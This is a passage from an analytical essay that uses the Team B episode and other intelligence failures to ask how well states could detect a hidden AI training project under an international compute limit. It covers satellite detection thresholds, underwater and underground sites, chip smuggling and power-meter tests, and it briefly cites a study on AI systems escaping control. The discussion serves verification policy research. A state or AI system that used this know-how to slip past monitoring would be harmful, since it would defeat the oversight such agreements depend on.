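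Two of the three panels had narrow technical subjects, Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third had to work out what Soviet leaders wanted their nuclear forces for, and "Team B" usually refers to this panel. The CIA chose Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, to lead it. Pipes took only two members from the CIA's list of candidates and found the rest himself. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

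Team B worked from the same intelligence as the official analysts (Team A). Its members had twelve weeks, which they admitted was not enough. According to their declassified report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), their task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested. The organisers deliberately chose people who already took a more pessimistic view than the agencies did, and nobody set up a panel to argue that the estimates overstated the threat.

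The two sides met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. The CIA sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals, professors and senior officials, and the analysts did badly. Pipes thought the agencies then drastically revised their estimate to match Team B's position. Howard Stoertz, who headed Team A, replied that the agencies had accepted some valid points but had mostly responded to growing evidence of a Soviet build-up.

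### How Team B reasoned

Team B complained mainly that the agencies relied too much on satellites and intercepted signals, which reveal weapons but not their purpose. Analysts filled the gap, often without noticing, by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, which Team B called "mirror-imaging". Most American officials thought a nuclear war would be suicide for both sides, so the analysts assumed that Moscow also wanted nuclear weapons only to deter an attack. Team B instead studied Soviet history and military writings, and concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

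This criticism was reasonable, since Soviet military journals did discuss how to win such a war. But Team B's rules for interpreting evidence nearly always led it to conclude that Soviet aims were aggressive. It treated aggressive statements to Soviet audiences as sincere but dismissed reassuring statements to Westerners as propaganda. It attributed Soviet caution to military weakness, and so expected the caution to disappear as Soviet forces grew. It also thought Moscow used arms talks to hold the United States back, so it counted a Soviet agreement to limit arms, as well as a Soviet build-up, as evidence of aggressive aims.

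Pipes was still reasoning this way ten years later. When Stoertz wrote that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on Pipes's views, Pipes replied that the Soviets had toned down their boasts about winning a nuclear war largely because they had learned from the publicity about Team B how much the boasts harmed their image.

Team B did some mirror-imaging of its own. The agencies disagreed about whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was meant for attacks on the United States or for targets nearer home. Team B admitted that the Soviets had few of the tanker aircraft and little of the refuelling training that the Backfire would need to attack the United States and return. But it pointed out that the US Air Force planned to refuel its FB-111 bombers on the way to Soviet targets, and argued that the Soviets could do the same with the Backfire. The Soviets eventually deployed it for missions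 around their borders, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat.

### The submarines that nobody had found a way to find

Team B's most famous argument was about submarines. American missile submarines were the safest part of the US nuclear force because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. US intelligence agencies thought this was unlikely to change within ten years. Team B noted that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, such as measuring magnetic disturbances, but the agencies had not seen a working system.

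Given all this spending, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more in the next few years.

This argument is partly right. Suppose an analyst starts with a 0.6 probability that the Soviet research has failed, 0.3 that it has produced a system the United States would see, and 0.1 that it has produced one the United States would miss. If no system appears, the analyst can rule out the second possibility. The probability of a hidden system rises from 0.1 to 0.14. But the probability that the research has failed rises in the same proportion, from 0.6 to 0.86, and is still six times as high. The probability that the Soviets have a working system, hidden or not, falls from 0.4 to 0.14.

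Team B noticed that a hidden system had become more likely but gave less weight to the possibility that the Soviet effort had failed, as ambitious research often does. Its more modest conclusion, that the chance of Soviet success was not zero, was sound. It also asked for a thorough review by neutral scientists but did not say what result would change its mind.

Some evidence could have counted against a hidden Soviet system for finding American submarines. If the system had existed, Soviet submarines and aircraft should have turned up near American submarines more often than chance would explain, and the US Navy could have checked whether they did. American scientists could also have tested whether the proposed detection methods worked at useful distances. If these tests had found nothing, Team B should have become more confident that the system did not exist.

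### What happened to the forecasts

Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the usual figure for that year is about 235. Leonid Brezhnev had promised in 1979, alongside the SALT II treaty, to build no more than 30 a year, but that was roughly the existing rate, so the promise probably does not explain most of the shortfall.

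Team B also expected the Soviets to continue with the SS-16, a road-mobile long-range missile, and to give it multiple warheads. The Soviets never deployed it, according to Soviet records examined in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008).

The same records show how accurate other Soviet missiles were. Accuracy is usually measured as the radius around a target within which half the warheads should land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile.

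| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles with separately aimed warheads, before Team B | about 470 metres | 650–700 metres |
| The same missiles, after Team B | about 400 metres | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

The agencies had already overestimated the accuracy of the first missiles, and their estimates moved further from the truth after the outside panel challenged them. The error mattered because a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened silo rises sharply with accuracy. For warheads of equal explosive power, a standard measure of this ability is inversely proportional to the square of the miss distance. By that measure, a missile with a miss distance of 400 metres is about three times as dangerous to a silo as one with a miss distance of 700 metres.

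The agencies were mainly responsible for the later mistake about the improved missiles, which they made after seeing the new tests. In 1981 they estimated that the Soviets could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of American missile silos by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that ability in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Team B insisted that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles had some inherent ability to shoot down ballistic missiles and that, combined with mobile radars and other equipment, they could become a significant missile defence. Some American analysts had long suspected this of one such weapon, the SA-5, because its range at high altitude seemed pointless against American bombers, which were meant to attack at low altitude. Garthoff says they were wrong, because the Soviets also had to defend themselves against other air forces in Europe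 and Asia.

That claim came from Pipes's panel, not the one on air defence. The panels also worked differently. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, praised the two technical panels for a real exchange of views that clearly helped the agencies, but said the choice of members had "predetermined" the conclusions of Pipes's panel. The report did not try to judge whose estimates were right, and the figures for missile accuracy show that a constructive discussion can still lead to a worse estimate.

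### The case for Team B

Pipes complained that the press and politicians asked why Team B had reached its conclusions instead of whether they were true. He also thought it made no sense to correct one year's estimate without finding out why earlier ones had gone wrong. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan similarly defended the choice of members. He wrote that the obvious people to invite to such an exercise in 1962 would have been those who had doubted the "missile gap", an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles that had alarmed Americans a few years earlier.

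The agencies' record did justify an outside check. In 1964 they expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, and Garthoff's CIA history gives the actual number as 1,371. The Air Force dissented because it expected more, but even it predicted only 600 to 900. Earlier, the agencies had expected the Soviets to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets built 709. Garthoff agrees that mirror-imaging contributed to some of these errors, since American analysts did not understand how much Soviet leaders worried about enemies close to their borders.

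U.S. intelligence agencies also overestimated Soviet forces at times. They exaggerated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles between 1959 and 1961. In the late 1960s they said the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, several years before a treaty limited each side to far fewer. Making every estimate more pessimistic would have improved the 1960s estimates of missile launchers, but pessimism made the estimates of missile accuracy worse.

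### The critics

Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an attempt to force the agencies into a bleaker view. He saw value in worst-case analysis but did not want it to dominate the official estimate, which he thought should show the president what was most likely to happen.

Opinion inside the government was less settled. In *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a CIA draft from February 1977, a reviewer wondered whether colleagues should revere Team B's report, discard it, or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction."

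Garthoff was much harsher after officials had declassified most of the records. He wrote that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*. Anne Cahn, who worked at the US arms control agency under President Carter and later wrote a book about the episode, came to a similar conclusion about Team B's specific claims about weapons.

These verdicts are fair to most of the forecasts but too sweeping for the exercise as a whole. Team B was right that the agencies had neglected Soviet military doctrine, and Stoertz himself credited the outside panels with helping to correct this. But analysts could not tell from what Soviet officers wrote about winning a war how many bombers Soviet factories would build or how accurate Soviet missiles would be.

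### From a dark estimate to an impossible standard

Team B's reasoning also affects how much detection a state requires. State A, in the earlier example, needed a detection probability of 0.9. Suppose its inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations by any known method, which is just enough. An official who reasons like Team B says there is a 0.3 chance that the rival would use a method nobody can detect. The detection probability falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. Even if inspectors caught every violation by a known method, it would rise only to 0.7, so A would refuse to sign.

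The official may be right to worry about unknown methods of cheating, but the probability assigned to them needs some support. If it rests only on the fact that nobody has seen such a method, no improvement in monitoring can reduce it. A clean inspection report will not reassure this official, because a successful cheat would produce one too. Team B's pessimistic view of Soviet aims would make the problem worse. If A put the chance of cheating at 0.8, and so needed a 0.975 chance of detecting it, A could sign only if the chance of an undetectable method were 0.025 or less.

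Team B applied similar reasoning to arms control. The first two stages of the SS-16 were identical to those of the SS-20, a shorter-range missile, and a covered launcher could hold either. Team B warned that the Soviets could secretly store third stages and quickly convert SS-20s into SS-16s, and it called the verification problem "sobering". This was a real difficulty for negotiators, and it shows why worst-case reasoning is useful for finding weak points in an agreement. But the fact that the Soviets could convert the missiles was not evidence that they planned to.

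### Into the SALT II debate and the White House

Several members of Team B took their arguments to the public. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending and made SALT II its main target. Pipes joined its executive committee in early 1977 and wrote a pamphlet for it on why Moscow wanted the treaty. Graham publicly criticized the plans for monitoring SALT II.

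Moynihan wrote in 1978 that the idea of the Soviets seeking superiority had gone from "heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year. Ronald Reagan belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger. According to Pipes, who joined the National Security Council staff, Reagan gave senior posts to nearly thirty of the committee's other members in the first weeks of his presidency.

Team B's influence is harder to establish. *Team B*, an article by Cahn and the historian John Prados in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examined whether the outside experts had contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. Pipes thought the experts had mostly expressed doubts that were already spreading, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have strengthened those doubts anyway. Not everyone on Team B rejected agreements. Nitze became Reagan's chief negotiator on medium-range missiles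 and worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart in 1982, but both governments turned it down.

### Hidden AI projects

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that mirror-imaging and the other faults that Team B identified still affect American assessments of rivals. The warning could apply to AI, since an American analyst might wrongly assume that Chinese officials share Silicon Valley's ideas about what advanced AI is for. But an analyst who avoids this mistake still needs evidence of what China is doing.

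In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips, which it could not talk about because of American export controls. Like Team B's argument about submarines, his claim attributed the lack of public evidence to the rival's need to hide it. But Wang had better grounds for suspicion, given the controls and the evidence of smuggling.

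Outsiders could also check part of the story. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. If training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, as estimated earlier, each chip would have performed about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second. That is slightly less than the useful speed of an H100, so the claim is plausible and DeepSeek did not need 50,000 chips to train V3. The calculation does not show how many other chips the company had.

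Suspicion of hidden projects can also be correct. In early 2026 a Chinese analyst who assumed that American companies had much stronger models than they had released would have been right about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The analyst could have pointed out that companies usually test a model privately before they announce it. But the analyst would have needed separate evidence to claim that Washington was running a similar secret military project.

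Worst-case assumptions about AI are especially misleading when analysts combine several of them. On the earlier figures, 10,000 hidden H100s would need about 290 days to reach a cap of 10^26 operations. If the cheater has five times as many chips, the chips are twice as fast, and better methods halve the computing needed, the time falls to about two weeks. But if each of these three assumptions has a one-in-ten chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand. A government might still prepare for that case, but it should know how unlikely it is.

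MIRI guesses that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. This estimate is more useful than a general warning about secret data centres because others can dispute the numbers. A government that always plans for 500,000 will demand far more inspection than one that plans for the middle of the range.

### What a fair review of AI would need

An American government considering an AI limit could ask outsiders to review its estimates of China, and Beijing could do the same with its estimates of the United States. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted such reviews to continue after 1976, but with a broader range of members and closer supervision. Senator Malcolm Wallop disagreed about the members and preferred separate teams that each made the best case they could. He also thought nobody could judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate.

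The two ideas are compatible if the teams argue opposite cases. One American team could argue that China was hiding a large training programme, while another argued that the chips already known to be in China could explain everything its companies had produced. Both teams would need the same access and time, and equally senior members. The official analysts would then write their own estimate and explain which arguments they had accepted.

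Each team should state probabilities, because "perhaps 500" Backfires could mean almost anything. Suppose Team B had given an 80 per cent chance that the Soviets would have at least 400 by early 1984, and Team A had given 20 per cent. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Soviets had fewer than 400, so Team B would have scored 0.64 and Team A 0.04, where lower is better. A single score proves little, but after fifty forecasts officials would have a fair idea of which team to trust.

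The teams should also agree in advance on tests that could prove them wrong. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts of power, so it should leave signs such as substations, cooling equipment and large orders to suppliers. Suppose the suspicious team puts the chance of such a hidden site at 0.3 and agrees that a particular search would have a 0.8 chance of finding it. If the search finds nothing, the team should lower its estimate to about 0.08. If the team refuses, it has to explain why the search was less likely to find the site than it had agreed.

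Analysts could test their methods on American companies first. One group would estimate a company's computing power using only the kinds of evidence available about China, and the company would then reveal the true figure. After enough trials, the government would know how often its analysts missed real data centres and how often they reported ones that did not exist.

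## Intelligence errors and confidence in detection

Governments mostly learn how good their monitoring is from real failures. A government that missed a weapons programme will doubt that it would notice the next one. A false alarm gives people a reason to ignore the next warning, even if that one is right.

### How much one mistake matters

Suppose a government thinks its monitoring is equally likely to catch 90 per cent of violations or only 50 per cent. It therefore estimates its chance of detecting a given violation at 70 per cent. Then it learns that it missed a programme. A miss is five times as likely if the monitoring catches only 50 per cent, so by Bayes' rule the government should lower its estimate to about 57 per cent. Catching the programme would have raised the estimate only to about 76 per cent. After the miss, the government would need three detections in a row to bring its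 estimate back to 70 per cent.

A false alarm may make a government trust its agencies' warnings less. State B, which initially put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent, was 69 per cent sure of cheating after an alarm that goes off for 90 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of honest behaviour. If a mistaken accusation convinces B that honest behaviour sets off the alarm 30 per cent of the time, the next alarm will leave it only 43 per cent sure. B might wait for a second, independent alarm before acting, but both alarms would go off for only 81 per cent of violations, and B would lose time waiting.

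### Six American estimates

| Subject | American estimate | What was true | When the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test | Probably mid-1953 (July 1949) | 29 August 1949 | September 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by 1961 or 1962 (1958) | About four operational launchers in 1961 | September 1961 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Suspicious activity at some military sites (1970s and 1980s) | A huge programme, partly inside civilian institutes | 1989–1992 |
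| Soviet nuclear warheads | About 33,000 at the peak | 40,000–45,000 | 1993 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Two sites on the bombing list (January 1991) | More than 20 sites | 1991 |
| Iraq's banned weapons | Chemical and biological stocks, and a revived nuclear programme (2002) | No significant stocks and no nuclear programme | 2003–2004 |

In 1949, American intelligence forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb badly but detected the test quickly. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific five days after the test, and President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, the CIA was still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The flight would have been enough to detect a violation of a ban on testing, but too late to stop a violation of a ban on building bombs, because the Soviets already had one.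 A government that discovers an AI model only after it is finished is likewise too late to stop it from being built.

In September 1961, after satellites had photographed enough Soviet territory to dispel the "missile gap", American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Embarrassment over their earlier overestimate may have contributed to their underestimates of Soviet missiles a few years later.

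The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then expanded its work on them through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but Western governments did not understand the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites had photographed some of the buildings, but a weapons factory can look like a vaccine factory from above.

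A weak American accusation may have helped to protect the Soviet story that the anthrax came from meat. In 1981 the United States said that Moscow was supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Independent scientists examined samples and found mostly bee droppings. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought for years that the meat story was plausible, but later led the team that showed the anthrax had come from the military site.

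Americans underestimated the Soviet warhead stockpile, and the error came to light because Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, volunteered in 1993 that it had peaked at 45,000 in 1986. Later outside estimates are nearer 40,000, still well above what Americans had believed at the time. The Soviets had not necessarily cheated, because the main treaties limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads in storage. Negotiators had chosen things that satellites could count. AI model weights are more like the warheads, since anyone can store them out of sight.

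### Iraq, before 1991 and in 2002

According to the US Air Force's official survey of the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors eventually found more than 20 sites in Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but American planners had put only two of them on their target list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had been inspecting Iraq's main nuclear centre for years without discovering the programme. Iraq was enriching uranium partly with giant electromagnets, a method Western analysts were not looking for. The United States had used it in the Second World War and then abandoned it as wasteful.

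Iraq then made its own claims very hard to believe. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present, and kept poor records. Until July 1995 it denied ever having produced biological weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq admitted to more and handed over a large collection of documents. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He was largely right, but his defection mainly convinced people that Iraq had been fooling the inspectors for four years.

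Iraq continued to obstruct inspections after it had little left to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam. This fear was reasonable, since the CIA backed a failed coup in 1996 and inspectors wanted access to sites belonging to the units that guarded him. The explanation fits the late 1990s much better than the first years of inspection, when Iraq was hiding an entire biological weapons programme. Saddam also told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Britain had refused inspectors between the wars for a similar reason.

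UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. Nobody had seen the weapons, but the agencies had also missed most of the nuclear programme that Iraq did have in the 1980s.

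After this history, inspections that found nothing gave almost no reassurance. Suppose an analyst starts out 70 per cent sure that a country has hidden weapons. If the analyst thinks inspectors would find them 80 per cent of the time, a search that finds nothing should lower the analyst's confidence to about 32 per cent. But if the analyst has concluded from an earlier failure that inspectors would find them only 20 per cent of the time, the same search should lower it only to about 65 per cent.

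Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Nine days later, in the week the invasion began, US vice-president Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Saddam Hussein was doing. Cheney was right about the agency's record before 1991, but ElBaradei was right this time.

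An American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks the same year. Searchers found only some old chemical munitions. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. In Britain, Lord Butler's official inquiry found signs that analysts had overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002 partly because they were overreacting to their underestimate of 1991.

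### After a false alarm

The mistake over Iraq affected how governments received later warnings. In 2007 Israel showed American officials evidence of a nuclear reactor under construction in the Syrian desert. American agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. President Bush decided not to attack. Vice President Cheney, who wanted to bomb the reactor, later wrote that his colleagues were wary because of the bad intelligence on Iraq. Israel destroyed the site that September.

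American agencies warned in late 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Several European governments doubted it, and some officials cited the intelligence failure over Iraq as a reason. Iraq was probably not decisive, because they had other reasons for doubt, including their belief that an invasion would be foolish. The warning was right, and some governments lost weeks in which they could have prepared.

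An American claim that China was hiding a huge training run would meet the same doubts. Officials could show a satellite picture of a building, but they would probably have to ask other countries to trust their account of what was happening inside.

### Are the failures typical?

The public hears more about intelligence failures than successes, because failures lead to inquiries and books, while successful monitoring is usually mentioned only briefly in a classified summary. If agencies caught 90 programmes out of 100, and the public heard about all ten failures but only five of the successes, the agencies would appear to have missed two programmes out of three.

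Some detection successes are well known. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba before they were all ready to fire, a few weeks after analysts had judged such a deployment unlikely. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, American satellites confirmed it, and South Africa called off its plans under pressure. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. They had been watching the plant for some time, and it had not yet begun operating.

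The public record may also make monitoring look better than it is, because it cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered. It is therefore a poor basis for calculating a detection probability, and more useful as evidence of what agencies tend to miss. Agencies did best with large objects that take a long time to build, such as missile silos, and worst with stored warheads and ordinary-looking laboratories. An AI project would involve a large data centre, which resembles the first kind, as well as stored weights and ordinary-looking research, which resemble the second.

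### What could give away a hidden AI project?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of the available methods, puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check. Satellites might therefore miss a site that could reach a cap of 10^26 operations in less than ten months.

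A state could also try to hide a much larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train AI under the sea on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. The site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and other countries can track the ships that lay power cables. It would be much harder to find afterwards, although maintenance might reveal it. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the digging as mining.

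Power use is much more revealing with a meter on the premises. Chips that train a model together tend to work in step, which leaves a pattern in the electricity they draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for this pattern at a site whose operator claims to be running finished models for customers. The test catches most hidden training runs within a day, whereas Biopreparat took years to uncover. But somebody has to know about the site and get permission to install the meter.

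Chip sales can reveal a project before anybody builds it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, thinks the leading American laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so investigators would have to follow many chips that belong to others. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had found the buildings for only 15 per cent, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Another 1.12 million chips were in the Chinese total but not linked to a particular company. A hidden project with 10,000 chips would need less than 1 per cent of those.

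An intelligence agency should be able to do better than a research group working from public documents. The IFP wants the US Commerce Department to track where American chips are sold, but this tracking will reveal less as China buys fewer American chips. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), China was drafting a plan in June 2026 to spend about $295 billion on a national network of data centres, with 80 per cent of the technology made at home. Foreign agencies would then have to estimate how many chips Chinese factories produce, with no sales records to check.

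Staff movements can be informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. This silence was unusual for a busy field, unlike the silence about submarine detection in the Team B case. The same method might work for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps only hundreds critical to the most advanced work. A foreign agency could notice if 50 of those critical staff left their jobs and stopped answering emails.

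Informants are probably the best way to learn what happens inside a building. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 92 per cent. With 50 people, it is about 22 per cent. A secretive government would also choose loyal staff and watch them closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of both whistleblowers and national intelligence as unclear for such reasons. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so a future project may have far fewer people who could reveal it.

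Software that searches for anything unusual is less likely to help. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources could reveal AI systems that have escaped control, quotes a security engineer on years of attempts to flag odd computer behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that." People who knew what a particular threat looked like and wrote rules for it had done better. Analysts know from experience what a missile base looks like, but nobody has yet uncovered a secret national AI project they could learn from.

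### Surprises from China

Outsiders have already misjudged Chinese AI several times. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China, although American export controls were meant to stop China from making such chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors so much that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. But DeepSeek had published V3 and described how it trained the model a month earlier. Investors had mostly overlooked this public information, so better spying would not have helped them.

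Smuggling leaves a more serious gap in what governments know. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If these were all H100s in one place, they could reach 10^26 operations in about three weeks. They were probably scattered, and many were doing ordinary commercial work. But such a wide range shows how little anyone could say about how many chips a hidden project might draw on.

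### How much computing does a dangerous model need?

The American companies surprised people as well. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them much stronger than Anthropic's best public model. At almost the same time, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimated how much computing its models needed. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

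Foreign analysts who judged Anthropic by its public products would have underestimated its best model and overestimated the computing power it needed. They cannot easily check the new figures without the models' weights. Anthropic had already acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what is happening inside AI laboratories.

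The disclosure weakens the case for a cap of 10^26 operations, which would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A cap of 10^25 would cover more models, but 1,000 H100s could reach it in under ten months. A site that size needs about a tenth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

Intelligence agencies may also have less time to find a hidden project. The table is based on a secret site with 10,000 H100s and a 5 per cent chance each month that agencies will discover it. The 5 per cent figure is made up because nobody has a well-founded one.

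| Operations the model needs | Training time | Chance of discovery during training | Chance if the site also takes a year to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 29 months | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 10^26 | 9.5 months | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5 months | 0.22 | 0.58 |

A government that overestimated the computing a secret project needed would also overestimate its chance of detecting the project in time. If it planned for 3 × 10^26 operations and the project needed only 5 × 10^25, it would put the probability of detection at 0.87 when it was really 0.58. State A, which requires 0.9, would refuse to sign in either case, but a state that required 0.8 would sign when it should have refused.

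backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. One such proposal is AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and make AI research public. As backslashN understands it, publishing the research is safe only if inspectors monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit it. If a much smaller group is enough, the published methods would help hidden projects too.

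This may be too pessimistic. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of training runs, replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models and that the largest had probably needed more than 10^26 operations. He cut his own estimate for one family of Claude models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models, a hidden project might still need about 10^26 operations, even with the latest methods. The effect on an agreement therefore depends on both Anthropic's number and which models governments most want to prevent.

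### States that depend on other people's intelligence

Most countries have no spy satellites and few agents in Chinese or American laboratories. One specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* pointed out that commercial satellite pictures and public announcements of chip purchases can help them track the largest data centres. They would have to rely on allies or an international body for information about smaller sites and anything inside a building.

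An ally may be mistaken or have its own reasons for making a claim. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up and whom the CIA could not question directly until 2004. Also in February 2003, the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told American officials that he was not convinced by the case for war. Governments with less information of their own had little basis for deciding whom to believe.

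An international body can combine its own measurements with intelligence from its members. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea and found that it had probably produced more plutonium than it had admitted. The United States then provided satellite pictures of two suspected waste sites, which helped persuade the agency's board to demand access to them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had still given other countries evidence that did not depend entirely on American claims.

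Nuclear explosions are even easier to monitor collectively. The organisation preparing to enforce a global ban on nuclear tests runs a worldwide network of sensors and shares the data with its member states. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Training runs produce no seismic signal that other countries could detect, so an equivalent body for AI would need the inspected states to share records. Daley suggests a jointly run secretariat that would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories. Its staff could still miss undeclared chips.

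Such a body could not yet rely on automated checks at most sites. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to make sure they stay off. Countries without satellites would have to get the images from someone else.

Access to another country's intelligence can disappear quickly. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images through an American government service. A country that relied on Washington to watch for Chinese violations of an AI limit could similarly lose much of its ability to detect them.

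## How the size of an AI lead changes the risk

An AI lead is the number of months by which one state's best AI is ahead of another's. If a cheater starts far enough behind, a government that discovers its secret project late may still have time to respond. So during a pause, the leading state can treat its lead as a margin for error in its monitoring.

### A margin measured in months

Suppose two countries agree to pause when the leader is six months ahead, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the leader stops but the rival secretly continues at a fraction s of its normal pace for T months, the rival gains sT months on the leader.

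| Pace of the secret project (s) | Months before discovery (T) | Rival's gain in months | Position at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 3 | Leader ahead by 3 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 6 | Level |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | Level |
| 0.5 | 18 | 9 | Rival ahead by 3 |

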